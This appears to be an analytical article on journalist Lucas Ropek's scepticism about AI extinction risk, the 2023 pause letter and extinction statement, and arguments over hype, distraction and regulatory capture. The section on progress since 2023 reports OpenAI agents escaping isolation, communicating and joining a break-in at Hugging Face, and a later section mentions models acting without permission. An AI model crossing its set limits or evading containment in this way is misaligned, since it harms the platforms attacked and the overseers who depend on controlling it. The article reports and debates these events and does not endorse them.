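# Lucas Ropek on AI extinction warnings and the 2023 open letters

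## Ropek's reporting and the two statements of 2023

Lucas Ropek is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the news site Gizmodo and later moved to TechCrunch. He is sceptical that AI could end humanity, and has written of "AI doomerism", a critical label for the belief that it is likely to. Two documents helped spread that belief to a wide public in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement).

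Both documents concern existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In the second case, people could survive but lose any say in what happens to them. Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both documents, on the risk that humans would lose control of the world, "much as gorillas have lost control over their own future because of humans". Gorillas still exist, but they have no part in the decisions that determine whether they survive.

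Ropek joined Gizmodo in 2021, after working at a daily newspaper in Massachusetts and a trade publication in California. His staff biography, Gizmodo's *Lucas Ropek*, lists his beat as cybersecurity, AI and cryptocurrency, along with "dumb things Elon Musk has said". Gizmodo's list of his posts suggests that he spent much of the spring of 2023 on spyware, leaks and hacking, but he also tried Google's new chatbot and judged it "just as unhinged as its peers". Over the following weeks he wrote about the low-paid workers who label data for a well-known chatbot, and urged journalists to worry less about the spectacle of AI and more about media companies automating their work. By December he was asking how "worthless" chatbots were proving in business software, and covering reports that portrayed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as manipulative and dishonest. Nearly all of this work is about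 products already on sale or the people selling them. Feedbagel's *Lucas Ropek*, an index of his articles, shows that he was at TechCrunch in July 2026, still writing mostly about AI companies. In one of those articles, he interpreted an Anthropic advertisement that played on public criticism of AI as another attempt by the company to look like the ethical member of its industry.

### The pause letter

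The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI lab to pause training immediately, for at least six months, on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors".

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, explained that the pause would apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which very few companies could build. Products already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue. Since there was no agreed measure of a model's power, the institute proposed using the total amount of computation in training as a proxy for deciding which models were "more powerful than GPT-4". A pause could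 then cover every training run above some threshold. The letter itself contains no threshold, so a company could have accepted the pause in good faith and still argued that its next model did not count.

The institute had no means of imposing a pause. The letter proposed that the labs agree to stop together and that, if they failed to do so quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The case for a joint pause rested on the institute's guess that the labs' leaders would welcome one but feared that rivals would overtake any company that stopped alone. A public commitment from all the labs would remove that fear. As a precedent, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them safely. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to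 get independent review before training future systems, and it agreed, adding that "that point is now".

The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking of very large stores of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would build the political will.

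The letter presents its risks as four questions. Two are about whether people should let machines flood the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehood, and whether they should automate every job. The other two, the only ones that concern existential risk, are about "nonhuman minds" that might come to outnumber and replace us, and about losing control of our civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and a sceptic about extinction could easily accept the first two dangers.

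Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Russell, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else learned of it only when they were asked to sign. The letter had more than 500 signatures when Gizmodo first reported on it. The institute had 27,565 by 5 May, and Michigan Public (2023) put the total above 30,000 at the end of that month. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak received most of the media attention, but the prominent signatories also included the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some early signatures were fake, because people had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and pranksters added names until the institute tightened its checks.

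The institute's list of leading signatories includes the heads of a few AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, which a halt in frontier training would have hurt most.

The institute's money came mostly from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it coins that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a website that tracks advocacy groups, values at $665.8 million. The institute's income in 2023 was only $624,714, of which one individual gave $600,000, and Buterin's gift covered the shortfall. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Musk provided the seed funding for its first academic grants in AI safety, shortly after its founding in 2014. Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*,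 still called the Musk Foundation a major donor in the week of the letter. The institute states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it takes no donations from AI companies, and that the only donor with a role in its decisions is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has sat on its board from the start. Both Tallinn and Musk signed the letter. Given Buterin's gift, it is hard to say that the institute depended on Musk's money in 2023, though Musk had helped to fund its early work.

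No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected one. He believed executives had kept going because competition had locked them in a "race to the bottom".

### The extinction statement

The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence, with no list of demands and no footnotes. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk that AI causes extinction should be "a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A short preface explains that the statement is brief because people who worried about the most severe risks found it difficult to say so, and the centre wanted to make this easier and let experts see how many others shared the worry.

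More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of release, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. It made news because the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies. Senior people from Microsoft also signed. Nobody from Meta's leadership did, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person.

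Academics were just as prominent. The list opens with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton had recently left Google to speak more openly about AI's risks. The list also includes a former president of Estonia, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. Several people signed both documents, including Bengio, Russell, Mostaque and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The two lists therefore don't represent opposing sides, though the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed only one.

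The press release describes the Center for AI Safety as a non-profit that works on research, advocacy and building up the field of AI safety, but names no funders. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in the release than the statement does. He wanted guardrails and institutions in place before more advanced systems arrived, and called for "global action" on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war. He also listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks that needed attention. The centre cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Gizmodo's report on the pause letter had quoted a similarly gloomy Monmouth University poll, in which only 9 percent of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm.

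The one-sentence extinction statement contains none of Hendrycks's proposals. It ranks a risk without specifying what anyone should do about it, whereas the pause letter demands an action from named kinds of actor for a stated time. Fortune (2023) reported that the new text, unlike the March letter, outlined no specific goals. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the statement was short enough to quote in full.

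A company head would have committed to much more by signing the pause letter than by signing the statement. If Altman had signed the letter, he would in effect have promised to stop work on OpenAI's next model, whereas he could sign the statement and continue that work. This does not show that he or anyone else signed in bad faith, since a person can sincerely believe the danger is grave and still think a six-month halt is the wrong response. But because the statement committed its signers to nothing, signing it is weak evidence of how seriously they took the risk, a point that critics of the industry soon used.

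### Who wrote Gizmodo's coverage

Gizmodo was one of the places where they made it. Ropek did not write everything the site published on the subject, though its tone is often close to his.

A colleague of Ropek's very probably wrote Gizmodo's report on the pause letter, because it does not appear in the site's list of Ropek's posts from late March to mid-April 2023, the weeks in which the letter came out. The reporter spoke to Russell and to two experts who had not signed: Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender. A headline digest credits the site's news report on the extinction statement to Thomas Germain, another colleague, though that credit is second-hand.

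The sharpest lines about the extinction statement come from two Gizmodo features that looked back on the year. *The Dumbest AI Moments of 2023* (2023) listed the statement among its dumb moments, describing it as "a bunch of millionaires wringing their hands" over something they would keep on building. The feature is written in the collective voice of "your old pals at Gizmodo" and is missing from the site's list of Ropek's posts for that December, which both suggest that someone else wrote it. A similar passage, *The experts tell us to be scared*, appears in a slideshow for ChatGPT's first anniversary and describes the signatories as "essentially begging the world to protect us" from their own work. Its author is unconfirmed. Both passages also make the statement look more like an industry product than it was. The anniversary piece calls all of the more than 350 signatories "executives in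 the tech world", though they included Hinton, Bengio and many other academics.

The signed work by Ropek consulted here includes no article on either document, so his view of extinction warnings is drawn from his wider coverage of AI. His closest piece is Gizmodo's *7 Times Smart People Said AI Would Spin Out of Control*, a slideshow of alarming quotations published in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. Its introduction contrasts companies "hoping to cash in" on the new technology with the academics and industry experts who were urging caution. Ropek asked whether the fear was "just further hype" or whether the critics "maybe have a point", and left readers to decide.

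By the end of the year he was more willing to answer the warnings. According to the summary line of an article that Gizmodo lists among his posts from around the turn of 2024, AI doomerism had been popular, but there was reason to doubt it because each day brought new evidence that the technology "just isn't all that advanced".

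## Is AI too limited to threaten humanity?

In a few sentences introducing *AI's World-Ending Capabilities Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Gizmodo's roundup of one week's AI news from December 2023, Lucas Ropek wrote that AI "isn't going to pose a threat to humanity anytime soon". He said people in Silicon Valley liked to claim that AI "could end the world as we know it", but that the week's news contained several examples of why they were wrong. According to Ropek, existing products failed at their limited functions about half the time, and when they worked they often did nothing "particularly revolutionary".

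Nine items follow, and most have little to do with that claim. Ropek wrote two of them. One is about a chatbot at a California car dealership, which web users tricked into offering a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. In the other, he reported that academics had found thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train image generators. Those images are a serious harm, but they aren't evidence that AI is weak. His colleagues covered OpenAI's new board, Anthropic's fundraising and a ban on generative AI in finished products for the card game Magic: The Gathering.

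Apart from the chatbot, only an item on botched AI restorations of old films describes the technology failing at a task. By contrast, Maxwell Zeff wrote that the new version of the image generator Midjourney had "truly wowed users", and an unsigned item calls a song generator in Microsoft's Copilot "impressive". The introduction may have been little more than a way to present the week's links, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory.

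Ropek described the evidence in more detail that week in Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar*. The dealership had bought its chatbot from Fullpath, which sells ChatGPT-based assistants to car dealers. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, had coaxed it into calling the one-dollar offer "legally binding". Fullpath replied that the bot served tens of thousands of real shoppers every day and that the pranksters had tried hard to trip it up. Ropek then tested a Massachusetts dealership's chatbot, which discussed Harry Potter and espionage and wrote a bad poem about Chevrolet before the service blocked him. He judged the technology "still deeply imperfect" and thought companies were rushing it out for fear of missing a trend. He also reported a test by the startup Patronus, which asked leading models about company filings they had in front of them. More often than not, the models refused to answer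 or made up figures.

### The missing premise

Ropek's argument has three steps:

1. Current AI products often fail at narrow tasks.
2. Systems that fail so often cannot endanger humanity.
3. So AI will not threaten humanity anytime soon.

Even if the first two steps are true, they support a conclusion only about the present. To reach "anytime soon", Ropek also needed to assume that AI would improve slowly, and he neither stated nor defended that assumption. Other sceptics have been more explicit. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but cites evidence that AI progress had slowed.

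The second step is doubtful too, because an unreliable system can still do a lot of damage if people depend on it. *Slopworld 2035*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this risk with a short story in which hype and greed spread mediocre AI through society, leading to nuclear war. Its writer generally dismisses stories about AI doom and does not offer this one as a forecast, and the story is not evidence that such a war is likely.

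Ropek also treated three separate questions as one: how reliable AI products are, what the best models can do, and whether capability amounts to danger. The Chevrolet chatbot is evidence only about reliability. Users reported getting it to write code to solve a complex equation, a task unrelated to selling cars. The underlying model was capable enough, but the product failed because nobody had managed to restrict it to its job. That makes the example slightly unsettling, rather than reassuring, for someone who worries about losing control of AI.

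How much harm an AI agent could do depends partly on its language model and partly on what the surrounding program lets the model access. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries out the answer. He writes that such agents "aren't necessarily dangerous" and that millions of software developers use them every day. The same model could be used on a car dealer's website or given free access to a company's servers.

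### AI progress since 2023

The assumption of slow progress has turned out to be wrong, and it is no longer true that the best models do nothing revolutionary. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

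In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) called the break-in a "tangible example of how AI can go rogue" and thought it helped explain why a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, spread so widely that September.

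None of this shows that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Proving a theorem does not give a model money, weapons or control over anyone. The break-in is more relevant because the agents crossed limits that people had set for them, but an attack on one company's platform is very far from a threat to the species. People who think the larger danger is real have to rely on judgement about what comes next. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. This figure is a personal estimate rather than the result of an experiment.

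Carl Franzen, a technology journalist at VentureBeat, is also a sceptic, but for a different reason from the one Ropek gave in 2023. He worries less that AI will kill everyone than that some people will use it to oppress and kill others. AI has to work fairly well to be useful for that, so his scepticism does not depend on AI being feeble.

AI products also still fail. Newport notes that coding agents make mistakes, and a model that scores well in mathematics can still be unreliable as a customer-service bot. Ropek's complaint about reliability has therefore held up better than the conclusion he drew from it.

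If by "anytime soon" Ropek meant only the three years since he wrote, his forecast was right, because AI has not come close to ending humanity in that time. But his reason was that the technology was too weak, and nobody can give that reason for ruling out a catastrophe in the next three years.

### "AI as normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view that holds up much better against this evidence because it does not depend on AI staying weak. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies gradually and left people in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely.

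Their economic argument is that a new method takes time to affect the economy, however good it is, because companies have to turn it into products and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they had much effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

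AI can perform much worse in use than in testing. Epic, a medical software company, sold a program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had made.

Ropek's chatbot stories are good examples of what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "capability-reliability gap". Ropek took such failures as a sign that the technology was not very advanced. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a reason why even advanced technology spreads slowly, and a disappointing product is weak evidence of how good the models will become. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might not have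 understood it.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on the difference between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The fear of losing control assumes that growing capabilities bring AI systems more power, and that more power lets them escape human control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can keep more capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining that much power. They propose familiar engineering measures: giving a system only the access its task requires, auditing and monitoring it, and building in circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold.

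Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt many of these measures out of self-interest, with regulation filling the gaps. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Cruise had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The Hugging Face break-in makes this harder to believe, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents contained and still failed. One failure does not refute a theory about what industries learn over time, but the theory allows for serious accidents while they learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs separate study, and that is a large omission if the question is whether humanity is safe.

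Slow adoption offers even less protection against deliberate misuse, as they acknowledged in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, but an attacker can use one immediately. The outcome then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society can absorb an attack and recover.

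Narayanan and Kapoor call this capacity "resilience". They want, for instance, better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials, and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. They prefer this to strict limits on who can have powerful models, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones and such limits would cause only a short delay. Yet they describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. Much of their reassurance therefore depends on work that, by their own account, the US government has mostly not done.

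Both men have since clarified how much AI progress their position allows for. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics." He said the framework was correct unless there was a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own development. He took that possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it".

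In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation on 10 November. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects on society will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

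This distinction makes the mathematical results somewhat weaker evidence, since a computer can check a proof line by line but can't check a research programme or a military plan that way. The results still matter, because the Riemann hypothesis was a real research problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models. If the agents begin to pass, the break that Narayanan described will look much closer.

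### Ropek's later writing

Ropek's position is harder to follow after 2023. His articles from early 2024, as Gizmodo lists them, are mostly about present harms. He reported that the Pentagon was using automation to decide where to carry out airstrikes, and complained that AI companies seemed to be racing to make online disinformation "terminal". By April he was also dismissing AI music as "little more than a very expensive joke", according to Gizmodo's summary of one article.

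These two attitudes are compatible, because software that writes bad songs can still help flood the internet with falsehoods, and a targeting system can get people killed without being brilliant. But the two attitudes are hard to reconcile with the December 2023 argument that poor performance was a reason not to worry. Ropek could answer that his argument was only about extinction.

In the summer of 2025, Ropek was writing about Sam Altman's optimism, including Altman's opinion that new graduates should be thankful for AI, according to Gizmodo. Feedbagel's list of his July 2026 TechCrunch articles includes brief reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for which the company promised improvements in cybersecurity and other areas, and on a model Meta was pitching for large software projects. These models are far more capable than a chatbot that gives away cars, though Ropek was largely relaying the companies'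 promises.

None of the articles in these lists is about extinction. In them, Ropek neither retracts what he wrote in 2023 nor repeats that the technology "just isn't all that advanced". He may have changed his mind about that, or had other things to cover. His later criticism is more often about the companies and executives selling AI than about whether it works.

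## Do extinction warnings serve the AI industry? Hype, distraction and regulatory capture

Lucas Ropek has written very little under his own name about why people warn that AI could end humanity. His April 2023 Gizmodo slideshow left open whether the fear was hype, and his December roundup for the site gave no motive for the warnings. His July 2026 article on an Anthropic advertisement was about the company's image rather than extinction.

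Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was much blunter. In a social media post in March 2023, he said the pause letter would add to the hype about AI, make it harder to deal with harms that were already happening, and probably benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain.

The hype claim is that warnings of AI's power advertise the products of those who warn. The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Critics often treat these as one argument, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a sincere scientist could still distract lawmakers, and a cynical executive could ask for self-serving rules and not get them.

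### Hype

When the extinction statement came out, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* also quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and thought they were bluffing. But he said most of them meant well. The hype claim therefore has a strong version, that the signatories don't believe their own warnings, and a weaker one, that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the signatories believe them.

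The commercial interest is real and has grown enormously since 2023. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, reportedly at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Investors who hear that a product may soon be smarter than its makers could well conclude that it will make a lot of money.

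But a motive doesn't prove the hype claim. Better evidence would be internal plans to use extinction warnings as marketing, signs that investors pay more after hearing them, or executives who sound more frightened in public than in private. Neither Baker nor Rushkoff offered PopSci any such evidence.

Warning that a product could cause human extinction is also an unusual way to sell it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe at its reactors. He takes this contrast as a sign that AI companies have invented a new trick. A simpler explanation is that many people in these companies are worried.

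The worry also extends well beyond people with shares to sell. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement, and the climate writers and pandemic specialists who also signed had no AI product to promote. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Academics can gain grants and prestige when people believe their field is important, but this is a much weaker incentive than a trillion-dollar share sale.

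Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a more direct test. Coxon had worked on training methods at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and he wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, however.

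Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. If he is right, they do the opposite of what the strong version of the hype claim predicts. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10 percent, and Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says its reporters spoke to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". It also concedes that warnings this vague are impossible to check.

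*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's post, in which he accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and urged researchers at other labs to consider following him. The post had more than 115 million views within days, and a company could get some benefit from that publicity, but few companies would have approved the text as marketing.

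Coxon's case is strong evidence against the strong version of the hype claim, at least for researchers. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, who have far more money at stake and have not resigned. Their companies' conduct is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, which must have cost them something. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

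None of this refutes the weaker version of the argument. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. He thinks they have done this so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Ball can therefore accept that Hubinger is sincere and still object that journalists treat the makers of AI as the authorities on whether it will kill everyone. He is right that their expertise is limited, because someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know how a society would respond to a dangerous one. But Ball says the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities, and readers who want to know how large the risk is need an answer about probabilities too.

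The warnings may be advertising, but they have also annoyed some important customers. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability".

### Distraction

Baker also complained that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". He listed biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. His institute wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices. Ropek was covering similar subjects in December 2023. Gizmodo listed articles by him that month on a loophole for police technology in the European Union's planned AI law, and on a US Senate bill to deny companies like OpenAI legal immunity for what their products generate.

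Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied to such critics that societies can manage several risks at once. He thought it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical paper on how people judge risks in public debate, makes a similar reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The paper asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them.

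This answers anyone who thinks the two concerns are incompatible, but the distraction claim is about what happens in practice. A parliamentary committee that can hold ten hearings a year and gives three to extinction has seven left for discrimination, fraud and everything else. But if alarm about extinction persuades parliament to fund a second committee, present harms could get more hearings than before. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for voters, journalists and lawmakers.

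There is now fairly good evidence on whether these warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Then they compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

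People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. Participants in general were much more concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation than about extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the experiments when it says they show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading some headlines, whereas critics are worried about years of news coverage and how governments use their limited time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the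 age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Kayser-Bril's April 2026 argument is about those institutions. He recalls that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by demanding more research, and says AI companies instead defend themselves by flooding the debate with potential future risks. According to him, US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not include the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed for a weaker version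 of the EU's AI Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but such an argument needs more support, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis. The paper breaks the distraction claim into a series of supposed effects, such as more hype and investment, and examines whether each one occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it took attention from current harms. For investment, it offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

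Kayser-Bril shows that von der Leyen's language changed, but not that the warnings made her favour weaker rules. Companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby for those anyway. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024, with obligations for AI used in hiring and other everyday decisions, so the warnings did not keep present harms out of the law. He complains that no executive who called for a moratorium in March 2023 stuck to it, but this is weak evidence, because the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed that letter and it asked for a joint halt that never came.

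### Regulatory capture

Gizmodo's *Congress gives Sam Altman a big kiss*, part of a feature whose author is unconfirmed, explains that a company might ask to be regulated because regulation can help the company "if it makes entering the market too expensive for new competitors".

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, regardless of size. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a firm with $10 million in revenue would have to spend all of it and would probably close. The large firm might welcome the rule even if it thought the rule was useless, because $10 million is a low price for having fewer competitors.

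But if lawmakers exempt firms with revenue below, say, $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays its 0.1 percent. So the first thing to look for in any proposal is who has to comply, and the second is whether the rule does any good. Aircraft certification is also expensive for newcomers, but few passengers would want to abolish it.

Altman's testimony to Congress is the usual evidence for regulatory capture. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. The senators were friendly, and one asked whether he would like to run the agency. Gizmodo's feature calls this a "grift" that regulators had fallen for. But a licence needed only for the most capable models would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else. It could have protected OpenAI from a well-funded rival whose models were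 nearly as capable, though not from a startup building an app.

Altman returned to the Senate two years later, in May 2025, with a different message. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if developers had to have their systems vetted before release. He also saw no need for the government's standards institute to set AI standards, though he said it could be helpful, and he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

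This counts against the simplest version of the capture claim. If Altman wanted costly rules to keep out competitors, he should have welcomed compulsory vetting, which OpenAI could afford more easily than most. It counts equally against treating his 2023 testimony as proof of deep concern. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute has an explanation that fits both hearings. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she says that public fear has made it impossible for technology companies to oppose all regulation, so the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". On this view, companies want influence over whatever rules are coming, strict or lax.

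Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more consistent. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made AI companies disclose more about safety. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the US aviation regulator's, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. In November he set out a legislative plan with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) also lists a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders had moved closer to this position, saying labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

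VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) took the appeals as an admission that the companies didn't trust themselves. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He had argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

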